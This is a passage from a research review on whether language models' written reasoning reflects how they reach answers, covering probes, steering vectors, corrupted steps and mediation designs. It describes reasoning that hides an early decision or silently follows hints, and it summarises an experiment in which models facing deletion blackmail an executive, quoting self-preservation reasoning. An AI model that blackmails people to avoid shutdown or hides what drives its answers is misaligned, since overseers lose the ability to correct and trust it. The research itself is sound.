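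But the type of corruption also matters. On multistep arithmetic, changed numbers spread more than three times as often as false statements. Jia and Mu argue that this is because a wrong number interferes directly with a calculation but is irrelevant to a logic or counting task. On two such tasks, changed numbers indeed spread slightly less often than false statements.

They then fitted a regression to all 28,584 continuations, including the extra ones. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the regression explained, the type of corruption for 0.8%, and the combination of the two for 0.4%. However, the published rates imply that the whole regression explains only about 11% of the total variation, so whether a particular error spreads depends mostly on other factors. The top level of the difficulty scale also consisted entirely of arithmetic with changed numbers, so some of the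 effect attributed to difficulty may be due to corruption type. Merging that level with the rest of BIG-Bench Hard lowers the share for difficulty only to 97.1%, so difficulty still explains more than corruption type.

### Steering whether errors spread

Jia and Mu also tried to steer Gemma, but they targeted whether the model follows a corrupted step, whereas Cox and colleagues had targeted the answer itself. Probes could partly predict this behaviour from the model's internal state around the corrupted step. The best probe predicted whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or let it spread with 75% accuracy, eight percentage points better than always guessing the most common outcome. An earlier version reached 99.9%, but it had mostly learned to recognise the type of corruption, which its training labels leaked.

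They took the direction that separated errors that spread from errors that didn't, and added it at layer 21 of 42, at strengths from −10 to 10. This had no effect. On questions where the model had ignored the error, none of the 726 steered runs gave a wrong answer. Where the error had spread, it still spread in 88% to 97% of runs at every strength, compared with 94% without steering. Random directions gave the same results.

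Pushing along eight directions at once, at the strongest setting, changed 14 of the 57 cases where the error had spread (25%, with a confidence interval from 15% to 37%). Cases where the model had ignored the error hardly changed, and there were too few cases where it had corrected the error to judge the effect on them. The effect depended on using the most directions, the greatest strength, and one of the two methods tested for choosing directions.

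This does not contradict Cox and colleagues' finding that steering can flip a model's answer, since a vector can control which answer a model gives without controlling how much the model relies on its own text. The result would fit the view that models work answers out as they write if that reliance were spread over many parts of the computation, so that no single direction could switch it off. But the steering may have been too weak. Jia and Mu scaled their direction to a length of one before multiplying it by the steering strength, while Cox and colleagues multiplied the full difference between two class averages. In the same Gemma model, random vectors of the size Cox and colleagues used changed many answers, while random vectors of the size Jia and Mu used changed almost none.

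### Recall questions and graduate-level science

The experiments on arithmetic and corrupted steps used small models, most of them not trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They compared a cleaned-up version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall, with GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

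Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways at many points in its reasoning. They used a probe to read the model's internal states. To get a forced answer, they cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option immediately. They also had a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and either name the option it seemed to be heading for or decline to guess. If the probe and the forced answer correctly predict the final answer long before the text reveals it, the model has settled on an answer without saying so, which they call performative reasoning.

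On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the reader of the text caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured this as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A difference of zero means that the answer becomes readable in the text as fast as it does in the internal state. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B (0.435 and 0.227), whose text lagged somewhat even on the hard questions.

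One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be correct in Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe's prediction changed to the new answer at about the same time.

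Han and colleagues object that a probe may detect the option a model is about to mention, but this cannot easily explain high probe accuracy before the model discusses any option.

The evidence that the models really change their minds is more mixed than the Python example suggests. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, moments such as backtracking and sudden realisations were about twice as common per step when the probe was not confident throughout (0.045 against 0.020). This is weaker than the abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. They also did not reliably coincide with the shifts. DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider after a shift on MMLU but not on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS-120B the text tended to change before the probe did. Hesitation in the text is therefore a sign that the model is uncertain about the question as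 a whole, but a poor guide to when it changes its answer.

Stopping a model early gives a rough idea of when its answer settles on harder questions. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was confident enough and used the probe's answer. This cut tokens by 68% on MMLU with a 95% confidence threshold and by half on GPQA-Diamond with an 80% threshold, and accuracy stayed at 97% of its original level in both cases. So even on graduate-level science, the model writes a good deal of its text after the answer is fairly settled, though the answer was not there at the start.

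The strength of a negative result depends on the probe. A standard linear probe, which looks at one token, predicted DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers only 32% of the time, close to chance. A probe that learned which earlier tokens to use and combined them reached 88%. An answer can therefore be present in a form that a single-token probe misses. Kudo and colleagues partly guarded against this by training a different probe for each position, and their patching results agree with their probe results.

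### What kind of difficulty matters

Models can settle on an answer before writing on some questions and work it out as they write on others. Kudo and colleagues make this point about Cox's 2025 pilot. Its sports questions need only factual knowledge, which a model can use without reasoning, and its probes did badly on logical deduction, where the model has to combine clues. Boppana and colleagues found the same difference between questions within a single model.

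The claim that models decide early on easy questions and late on hard ones is useful only if difficulty can be measured in advance. Jia and Mu use the model's accuracy, which works within MMLU for Gemma but poorly elsewhere. Gemma scored 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, and errors spread in 40.9% of cases (about 25% after the correction). Llama 3.1 8B had a similar score on GSM8K, 55.3%, but errors spread in 12.4% of cases. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored only 38.5% on GSM8K, yet errors spread in 5.1% of cases, perhaps because its training had taught it to check its work.

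Accuracy also doesn't distinguish questions that take many steps from questions about facts the model lacks. Writing at length helps mainly with the first kind. Among the MMLU subjects, errors spread most often in "global facts" (54%), although that estimate rests on only 54 cases. Errors probably spread there because Gemma lacked the facts and relied on the planted statement, rather than working out the answer as it wrote.

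The accuracy gained by reasoning, which Cox and colleagues measured, is closer to what matters. But it is averaged over a whole benchmark, so if reasoning corrects some answers and spoils as many others, the gain is zero even though many answers changed. This may partly explain why reasoning barely raised accuracy on LogiQA in the tests by Lanham and colleagues, even though the answers depended heavily on the reasoning.

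A better measure would apply to one question and one model at a time. One could stop the model where its reasoning would begin, make it answer immediately, repeat this many times, and count how often the immediate answer matches the one it reaches after reasoning, whether or not that answer is correct. If they nearly always match, the model probably has an answer before it reasons. If they match no more often than chance, it probably works the answer out as it writes. Boppana and colleagues come close to this by forcing answers at the start of the reasoning, and their results separate MMLU from GPQA-Diamond as expected.

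The measure has to use the same prompt as the reasoning, because Qwen 2.5 7B computed more in advance when the prompt called for less writing. Even with the same prompt, forcing an answer may make the model do a calculation it would otherwise have done later, so the result is more convincing if a probe can read the same answer at the same point.

Whether a model works the answer out as it writes may also depend on the model. Boppana and colleagues' probes could decode answers to MMLU questions early in the full DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On the same questions, probes on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning.

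Difficulty is not the only factor, though, because a model doesn't need to work out the answer if something other than the question settles it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning usually contained at least one step that made a lasting difference to the outcome. When the prompt included a hint that an expert favoured a certain option, the reasoning usually had no such step. The model's answer matched the hinted option 37% of the time without the hint and 95% with it.

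A steering vector might act like the hint, supplying an answer that the model would otherwise have worked out in writing. Sorting the questions by how often the model's immediate and final answers match before steering would help to test this. If a vector taken from the start of the reasoning works by shifting an early answer, it should change few answers on questions where there is no early answer, except by disrupting the model. Cox and colleagues found that incoherent reasoning was most common on logical deduction, which is consistent with that prediction, but they compared whole tasks, which differ in more than difficulty.

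## Whether the steered answer travels through the text or around it

When steering turns a "no" into a "yes", it may have changed the written argument, which then led to the "yes", or it may have changed the answer directly, regardless of the argument. Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. both compared unsteered runs with runs steered until the answer was complete, which measures the combined effect of both routes. To separate them, researchers have to steer the writing and the answering independently.

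### Four runs from two switches

Suppose researchers let a model write its reasoning once with steering and once without, then remove the final answer from both texts. They paste one of the texts after the question and let the model answer, again with or without steering, which gives four combinations. The probabilities of the steered answer in the table are invented. In a real experiment, each would be an average over many questions and sampled texts.

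| | Text written without steering | Text written with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Steering off while answering | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Steering on while answering | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Write p(a, t) for these chances, where a is 1 if steering is on while the model answers, and t is 1 if the model wrote the text under steering. Then:

- total effect = p(1,1) − p(0,0) = 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65
- direct effect = p(1,0) − p(0,0) = 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20
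- effect through the text = p(0,1) − p(0,0) = 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50
- interaction = p(1,1) − p(1,0) − p(0,1) + p(0,0) = 0.70 − 0.25 − 0.55 + 0.05 = −0.05

The direct effect, the effect through the text and the interaction always add up to the total effect of steering. If the text had no effect on the answer, pasting steered text into an unsteered run would leave the chance of the target answer at 0.05. Steering only the answer would also leave it at 0.05 if steering worked entirely through the text.

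The interaction is the effect the two routes have together beyond the sum of their separate effects, and it can be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks a disease jointly with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein has any effect on its own, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works. Steering could behave like this. An unsteered model that reads "bicycle kicks are common in basketball" might reject the claim, and a steered model that reads an accurate text might follow the text. The answer would then change only when the model was steered and also read the false claim.

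In the invented example, the interaction is slightly negative because the direct push has less to change when the text already leads to the steered answer. How large this overlap looks depends on the scale. If the two effects added up in log odds instead of probabilities, the chance of the steered answer with both would be 0.89. The actual chance is 0.70, so the routes overlap a good deal on that scale.

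These quantities come from mediation analysis, which medical researchers use to study how treatments work. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a scheme by VanderWeele in which the effect through the text would be called the "pure indirect effect" and the interaction the "mediated interaction", and it gives formulas for both. The simpler version in *Causal mediation analysis* has only a direct and an indirect effect, so it must include the interaction in one of them. Including the interaction in the effect through the text would lower that effect from 0.50 to 0.45.

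The saved text must stop before the model gives any verdict, because a model may copy an answer it finds in the pasted text. *The Last Word Often Wins* describes a way to check for copying. It pairs correct or corrupted steps with a correct or wrong final line, using 300 GSM8K problems for each combination. If the model relies on the steps, accuracy should depend on them whatever the last line is, but if it copies, accuracy should depend only on the last line.

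"The text" here means only the words, not the internal states the model computed at those positions. When a model answers after writing a hundred words, it attends to those states, and if steering was on, they contain the added vector even where the words are unchanged. An influence carried by these states therefore counts as going around the text. Pasting the words into a fresh, unsteered run makes the model compute the states again, so only the influence of the words survives.

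### What the steered reasoning suggests

Cox and colleagues measured only the equivalents of p(0,0) and p(1,1), as did Esakkiraja and colleagues. Both groups therefore know the total effect but have to infer the routes from what the models wrote. Cox and colleagues see evidence of a direct route in non-entailment, which made up about a fifth of their relabelled sample, because true premises cannot have produced a verdict that contradicts them.

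This is good evidence that a direct route exists, at least for those questions. But it does not show how much of the steering's effect is direct, since steering may also have acted directly in cases where the text happens to support the answer.

Confabulation is similarly weak evidence that the steered answer travels through the text. If the model writes that Messi is a basketball player and then gives the steered answer, the false premise is a plausible cause, but the model might have given that answer anyway. With the invented numbers, the answers to a quarter of the questions would flip even if the model read unsteered reasoning. For some of those questions, the steered reasoning would contain a false premise that made no difference to the answer.

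Researchers can test a suspicious sentence in a model's reasoning by removing it and letting the model continue from there. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario. The model manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon. In some runs, it blackmails him. The researchers removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning and generated the rest 100 times. Because models often restate a removed idea, the researchers also looked at the runs in which the idea never came back.

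Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", stopped reappearing after being removed one to four times, and removing them hardly changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The sentence that reads most like a motive can therefore have little effect on the outcome compared with other parts of the same text. The same test would show whether the false premises in confabulated reasoning affect the answer.

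### Steering the words of the answer

Cox and colleagues acknowledge a less interesting explanation for non-entailment. They steered the answer tokens too, so part of the effect may be a bias toward certain answer words at the last moment, with no change to an early answer or to the reasoning. They suggest testing this by switching the vector off before the final-answer phrase, but leave that experiment to future work.

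They think the uncertainty is about where the steering acts, not what the vector w represents. They computed w from states that precede the reasoning, and the steered models wrote false premises well before they reached an answer, which a bias toward answer words would not explain. This is a fair defence of the claim that w means something, but it does not help interpret the flip rates, because nobody knows how many of the flips required more than that bias. They therefore describe w as a causal, answer-relevant direction and stay neutral on whether steering it changes an early commitment.

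It is easy to switch the vector off too late, because the models sometimes gave their verdict in words, such as "This is implausible because", before the formal "So the best answer is". When Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 extract the reasoning for their wrong-reasoning test, they told it to treat such remarks as part of the conclusion. A steering experiment needs the same rule. Otherwise the vector would still be active while the model wrote "implausible", and the model would then only have to pick the answer letter that matched the word.

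Even then, the steered states at the earlier words would remain available when the model answered. Researchers would learn most from comparing four conditions:

- steering throughout
- steering that stops before the verdict
- the same steered words pasted into an unsteered run
- no steering at all

The drop between the first two conditions would measure the bias on the answer words. The next drop would measure the influence of the leftover states, and the last drop would measure the influence of the words.

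### Comparing runs with and without reasoning

Removing the written reasoning is another way to estimate its contribution. At the strongest steering setting, Esakkiraja and colleagues induced a tool call from Qwen3-4B in 62% of When2Call cases with reasoning on and 29% with it off. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a similar pattern when they steered models toward emotions. Steering toward anger tended to make models assign more blame and recommend harsher punishment when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, the shift shrank, vanished or reversed in some models.

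Both results suggest that writing amplifies the effect of steering. A model that writes hundreds of tokens under steering also reads its own steered sentences, so a small bias in early sentences can add to the bias in later ones.

However, the difference of 33 percentage points between 62 and 29 does not measure the text's effect. A model with its reasoning switched off has no text to read, whereas measuring the direct effect in the four-run design requires the model to read text that it wrote without steering. That text supports the original action and might lead the model to keep it, in which case the direct effect would be smaller than 29 points. Mediation researchers call an effect measured with the intermediate step fixed at a chosen value a "controlled" direct effect, which need not equal the direct effect when the step takes its usual value.

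Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the model while it read the prompt, which could have changed how it represented the request. The four-run design would count this influence as an effect through the text where it changed what the model wrote, and as direct otherwise.

Written reasoning does not always amplify an intervention. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that intervening on internal features that contribute to both a model's reasoning and its direct predictions had similar effects on the answer whether the model reasoned in writing or answered directly. In a test of Gemma 2 9B, the effect was 0.77, compared with 0.002 to 0.041 for control sets of features. These features can evidently influence the answer without any written reasoning. When the model does reason in writing, they could still act mainly through the text, because a model can have both a direct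 route and one through the text, and use whichever the prompt allows.

### Moving the text to another prompt

The most direct test of the written route, p(0,1), gives a model text produced under some influence and has it answer without that influence. Researchers have mostly done this with hints in the prompt, which only roughly approximate a steering vector.

Macar and colleagues fully describe the experiment behind the "nudged reasoning" post. Copying more sentences of hinted reasoning into a hint-free prompt led the model to give the hinted answer more often. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. The influence usually grew gradually over the text instead of coming from a single sentence. Models given the hint also wrote "Wait", a common sign that a model is about to reconsider, 30% less often.

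Macar and colleagues conclude that the text a model writes when given a hint reflects genuine but biased reasoning more than a defence written after the fact. They point out that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which would be surprising if models simply adopted the hinted answer and argued for it. They accept that the reasoning is partly post-hoc, because the hinted answer encourages arguments for it.

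The experiment shows that the text alone can carry much of the hint's influence. An unhinted model that reads the text continues toward the hinted answer, although it could have rejected the argument and started again. The gradual rise in the chance of the hinted answer is weaker evidence, because Macar and colleagues selected runs that ended in that answer. In any run chosen for its final answer, with or without a hint, the chance of that answer has to climb from its starting level to nearly 100% by the last sentence. A comparison with unhinted runs that ended in the same answer would show how much of the climb the hint explains. The lack of sudden jumps is still informative, because the chance should have jumped if the model had hidden its decision behind one decisive false claim.

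They also estimated how much of a hiring bias passes through the text. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates with identical résumés and names that suggested either a Black woman or a White man. Using a statistical model, they attributed 77.5% of the difference in decisions, averaged over eight résumés, to which kinds of sentences appeared in the reasoning. The estimate was statistically significant for five of the eight.

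This figure may be too high because it is based on correlations. If the model was already leaning toward rejection, that tendency could have produced both the rejection and a sentence about the candidate being overqualified. In an extreme example from Macar and colleagues, nearly every text that includes "Therefore, the answer is no" ends in "no", but the sentence has almost no effect of its own.

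Zaman and Srivastava come closest to the four-run design, again using hints. They measured the direct effect by giving the model a hinted question with reasoning it had written without the hint. They measured the effect through the text by giving it the original question with reasoning it had written with the hint. In both cases they recorded the change in the probability of the hinted answer. Their formulas match the ones above, with the hint in place of steering, but they do not report an interaction.

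The experiments used three kinds of hint on three small instruction-tuned models. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the effect through the text was clearly above zero for every model and task, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was larger for Gemma 3 4B on two sets of science questions, while the effect through the text was larger for Llama 3 8B on two of the three tasks. When the prompt contained the answer as metadata, the direct effect was generally larger. When black squares marked the suggested option, as they had marked the correct options in the solved examples, the effect through the text was generally larger.

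Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata reveals the answer outright, so the model can reach it with little reasoning, while the squares are subtler and influence the answer through the reasoning. Steering vectors might differ in the same way. A vector that mostly encodes an answer word should affect the answer directly, and one that encodes a general idea such as "these things belong together" should act more through the text.

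Hint-related words also appeared in the models' internal states while the models wrote reasoning that never mentioned the hint. The words appeared near "answer", at transitions such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. An influence that recurs at so many points fits nudging better than a single decision at the start.

Some of the texts classified as silent probably did mention the hint, so pasting them would also have pasted the hint. The language model that checked for mentions agreed with the researchers' labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These figures imply that about one in eight of the texts it classified as silent mentioned the hint, which is probably too few to explain an effect as large as the direct one. However, the hinted text does not always make the hinted answer more likely. In Qwen3-32B,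 a reasoning model, text written under the metadata hint made that answer less likely.

Moving text can also understate its role, because the receiving model would not have written it. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. About a quarter of the sentences written by hand or taken from other runs had no visible effect on the reasoning just after them, compared with 11% of sentences the model had generated at that point. Steered text is similarly foreign to an unsteered model, which may ignore or correct a claim that it would have accepted while steering was on. The difference would then appear as interaction in the four-run design.

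Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that text rewritten under steering kept about half of the steering's effect after the steering stopped.

### Steering whether a model uses a written step

All these methods treat the model's reliance on its text as fixed and vary the text or the steering. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to change that reliance. To find which steps a model uses, they first scored each step in its solutions to maths problems. They slightly changed the numbers in the step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its original final answer fell or rose.

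They did this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score, which they call the True-Thinking Score, is the average size of the two changes:

score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps corrupted|)

As an invented example, suppose corrupting a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the other steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are corrupted. The score is ½ (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. Testing only with the other steps intact would have made this step seem hardly to matter, because the others could make up for it.

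On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% of those by Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, scored close to zero (0.005 or less). Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative, and found them interleaved with steps that affected the answer in the same chain of thought. The models kept most of their accuracy when the lower-scoring half of the steps was removed, which supports the scores.

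The steering vector was the average state at the end of high-scoring steps minus the average at the end of low-scoring ones. Zhao and colleagues applied it to every token of one step in two tests on three reasoning models. In the engagement test, the step contained an error but the model still answered correctly. Adding the vector should make the model follow the error and answer wrongly. In the disengagement test, the error had misled the model, and subtracting the vector should restore the correct answer. The table shows success rates averaged over three sets of maths problems.

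| Model family | Engagement: vector / random push | Disengagement: vector / random push |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 53% / 3% | 60% / 26% |
| Llama 3.1 | 23% / 4% | 46% / 33% |
| Nemotron | 45% / 11% | 67% / 56% |

These rates come from the best layer for each method, so they make every method look better than it would at a typical layer. The engagement results are more convincing than the disengagement results, because random pushes seldom made a model follow an error. However, any wrong answer counted as a success, so some of the models may have made a new mistake instead of adopting the one in the text. Random pushes succeeded much more often at disengagement, probably because almost any disturbance to the tokens of a faulty step can make its wrong number harder to use.

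Adding the vector raised attention to the steered step by 193% on average, and subtracting it lowered attention by 32%. The vector also worked on problem sets other than the one it came from. When a model had written a correct check of its own work and then ignored it, adding the vector to the check recovered the right answer up to about 51% of the time.

Jia and Mu tried to steer whether Gemma 2 9B followed corrupted steps and found no effect from a single direction. Zhao and colleagues used the full difference between the two averages instead of scaling it to a length of one, which fits the suspicion that Jia and Mu's steering was too weak. They also studied reasoning models, which may be another reason the results differ. They describe their result as an existence proof, and their score as an approximate probe that suits mathematics, where changing a number reliably changes the argument.

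If a model's use of its text depends on an internal state, then a vector meant to change the answer might also change how much the model relies on that text. This would appear as an interaction in the four-run design. Researchers could also steer a model toward an answer, subtract the vector of Zhao and colleagues from its written steps, and count how many flips remain. The remaining flips would mostly have bypassed the text, provided that a random push of the same size did not remove just as many.

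## Whether written reasoning can overrule a steered answer

In every steering experiment some answers stay the same, possibly because the model reasoned its way back to them. Without steering, text can overrule an early answer, as the edited reasoning on anachronisms did in the instruction-tuned models that Cox and colleagues studied. They describe such early answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that a contrary argument can overturn them. A steered answer should be harder to overturn, because the model has to write the contrary argument itself while the vector influences every token.

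### A reasoning model that barely moved

Cox and colleagues also ran their probes and steering on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. Its early answers were much harder to read than those of the instruction-tuned models on logical deduction, social judgements and sports, but the probe still had an AUC above 0.9 on anachronisms. Steering changed barely more answers than the orthogonal control did on all four tasks, even anachronisms.

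Both flip rates were low, whereas random vectors had changed many answers in the smaller models. At moderate strengths, GPT-OSS-20B mostly kept its answers regardless of the steering direction. Strong steering did damage the model, and the researchers left out control results at strengths where they could extract an answer from fewer than half of the outputs.

They suggest that reinforcement learning explains the result. It rewards a reasoning model for answers it reaches after writing, so the model may learn to do most of its reasoning in the text. Its final answer would then depend more on the written tokens and less on any early inclination, even one that a probe can detect.

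This guess also assumes that the written reasoning stayed accurate even though the vector was active throughout it. If steering had inserted false premises, as it did in the smaller models, a model that relied on its text would have flipped more often. Something like this may have happened with Qwen3-4B, whose tool decisions Esakkiraja and colleagues changed more easily with reasoning on than off. Many decisions in their experiments resisted steering, but enough changed to show that a reasoning model can be steerable.

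If the guess is right, GPT-OSS-20B would also follow edited reasoning more often than the instruction-tuned models do, but Cox and colleagues ran their editing tests only on the instruction-tuned models.

### A vector that misses

The steering may not have reached whatever determines the answer. Cox and colleagues steered only at the layer where the probe worked best, which may not be the layer where steering has the most effect on the answer. They also said that their method may not be sufficient to control reasoning models.

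The best direction for steering can also differ from the best direction for probing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions in three instruction-tuned models, from the plain difference of means to a direction adjusted for how widely each class spreads, which usually makes a better classifier. The paper scaled each push so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was.

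That is mildly reassuring about Cox and colleagues' vector, which was a difference of means. Trained probes seem to benefit more from correction. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a method that restricts a probe to directions with a large effect on later computation. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma and was greatest in early and middle layers. The probes' median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

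GPT-OSS-20B has a further complication, its mixture-of-experts design. At each such layer, a component called the router multiplies the token's vector h by a matrix R to score the sub-networks, or experts, and sends the token to those with the highest scores. Steering changes the scores:

R(h + αw) = Rh + αRw

Unless Rw is zero, the push can send the token to different experts than usual. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) made Rw zero by removing the part of the vector that the router responds to, and they also kept the routing scores steady at selected later layers. They tested six mixture-of-experts models. In one test they used 200 questions about common misconceptions, and in another they tried to replace 200 facts with false ones. The table shows the results for one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B.

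| | No steering | Ordinary steering | Routing preserved, difference of means | Routing preserved, means and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the truthful answer | 41% | 42% | 47.5% | 55% |
| Prefers the false replacement fact | 13% | 13% | 74% | 90% |
| Keeps a neighbouring fact | 88% | 85.5% | 14% | 29.5% |

These tests compare the probabilities of candidate answers, so the model writes no reasoning. Ordinary steering still failed on GPT-OSS-20B, which weakens the case that reasoning protected the model from steering in Cox and colleagues' experiment.

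Routing is probably only part of the explanation. Ordinary steering had more effect on some other mixture-of-experts models, raising the share of replaced facts from 25.5% to 48.5% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The ordinary method also built its vectors differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of routing. Preserving the routing made steering less precise, since most neighbouring facts changed too.

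### Models that interrupt themselves

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that a model can recover while steering continues, reported in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They gave five instruction-tuned models 38 requests to explain how to do something, and steered each response toward an unrelated topic. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The steering vector was still active during this second attempt, which included a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.

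Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each response wherever the text explicitly started over and scored each attempt for relevance. Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8%. The other four models improved in this way in less than 1% of responses. Cox and colleagues also steered two of these four, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These figures don't count responses that returned to the subject without announcing it.

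Several controls support the link with steering. The five models never started over in 7,892 unsteered responses. The original steering vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features. Vectors made from random Wikipedia articles produced almost the same recovery rate (3.6%). Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features that were active about as often did not.

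To find out what triggers a restart, researchers copied the off-topic opening of a steered response into a new run without steering and let the model continue.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Starts over | Improves when it starts over |
|---|---|---|
| Steering off, off-topic opening supplied | 7.0–13.5% | about 95% |
| Steering on throughout | 2–3% | about 50% |

Reading its own off-topic text is therefore enough to make the model start over, even if it can't detect the steering. The difference in how often it starts over is hard to interpret, because the steered comparison left out requests on which the model had corrected itself early. The difference in success is more informative, and suggests that continued steering spoils many of the corrections.

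What happens after a restart is less clear. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 cases of recovery and compared the text after the restart with what the steered model wrote after a supplied on-topic opening of the same length. The text after a natural restart scored 54.5 for relevance, the continuation of the supplied opening 30.4, and steered text with no opening 8.7. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. Selection may explain some of the rest, since they chose the natural cases because the model had recovered.

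Steering toward a wrong answer is harder for a model to notice than steering toward a wrong subject. A sentence about body positions is out of place in an explanation of probability, but "bicycle kicks are common in basketball" is on topic, so the model has to check it against what it knows. For a related reason, McKenzie and colleagues avoided steering with abstract features, which models struggle to recognise as abnormal. Models recovered most often when the steering was slightly weaker than the researchers' standard strength. Even weaker steering rarely pulled models off topic, and stronger steering left them unable to write a coherent correction.

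When Llama-3.3-70B was told to stop and return to the subject if it went off-topic, the share of responses in which it started over rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and about half of these attempts still succeeded. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also made it start over more often, but its attempts were no more successful.

### Rechecking without a change of answer

Reasoning models often write "Wait", but this may not make them more likely to correct steered answers. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found that the rechecking rarely produces a new answer. Three 32-billion-parameter models answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. In 84–89% of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer, which it stated about five to nine times on average before stopping.

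The researchers also found a direction in the model's internal state that affects whether it rechecks its answers. After each proposed answer, they had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then subtracted the average internal state for low ratings from the average for high ones. Steering against this direction just after a proposed answer made the next word 36 to 42 percentage points more likely to be "Wait", "But" or something similar, while steering along it made such a word 22 to 34 points less likely. Steering toward confidence from a proposed answer onward shortened the reasoning by about 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy.

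If an answer vector also raises this internal confidence, the model would be less likely to recheck the steered answer. Researchers could test this by steering toward a wrong answer while lowering confidence, and counting how often the model returns to the right one. The high share of runs with a single answer suggests that more rechecking alone would correct few steered answers, but in those runs steering had not introduced an error for the model to find.

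### Predicting success without producing it

A model's internal state may predict whether its reasoning will succeed, so steering that state toward success might help the model overcome a mistake. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, using a model with 3 million parameters, small enough to search thoroughly. They trained it on a puzzle in which the player combines up to six numbers to reach a target. For example, with 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, 10 × 50 − 75 works, but starting with 6 × 75 = 450 is a dead end. The model writes each step and can go back to an earlier one.

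The model solved 71% of the puzzles. Probes predicted whether an attempt would succeed better than chance early in the reasoning, and with an AUC of about 0.94 by the end, when the text has nearly determined the outcome. The researchers then steered with probe weights, differences of means, and vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely. In one comparison on 256 puzzles, the difference of means corrected five answers and made four correct ones wrong, while the optimised vector corrected five and made three wrong. Steering at more points in the reasoning changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

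Because these vectors were optimised, the failure cannot be explained by the researchers having borrowed a direction meant for reading the model's activations. Still, the result applies only loosely to answer steering. A vector can favour the answer "yes" on every question, but a correct solution is a different sequence of sums in each puzzle, and a single fixed vector cannot contain them all.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar result on medical questions. A probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002). About 88% of the signal in the steering vector overlapped with computation that the task needed. So even when an answer can be read early, as in GPT-OSS-20B on anachronisms, steering along the same direction may not work.

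### Steering reasoning that has no words

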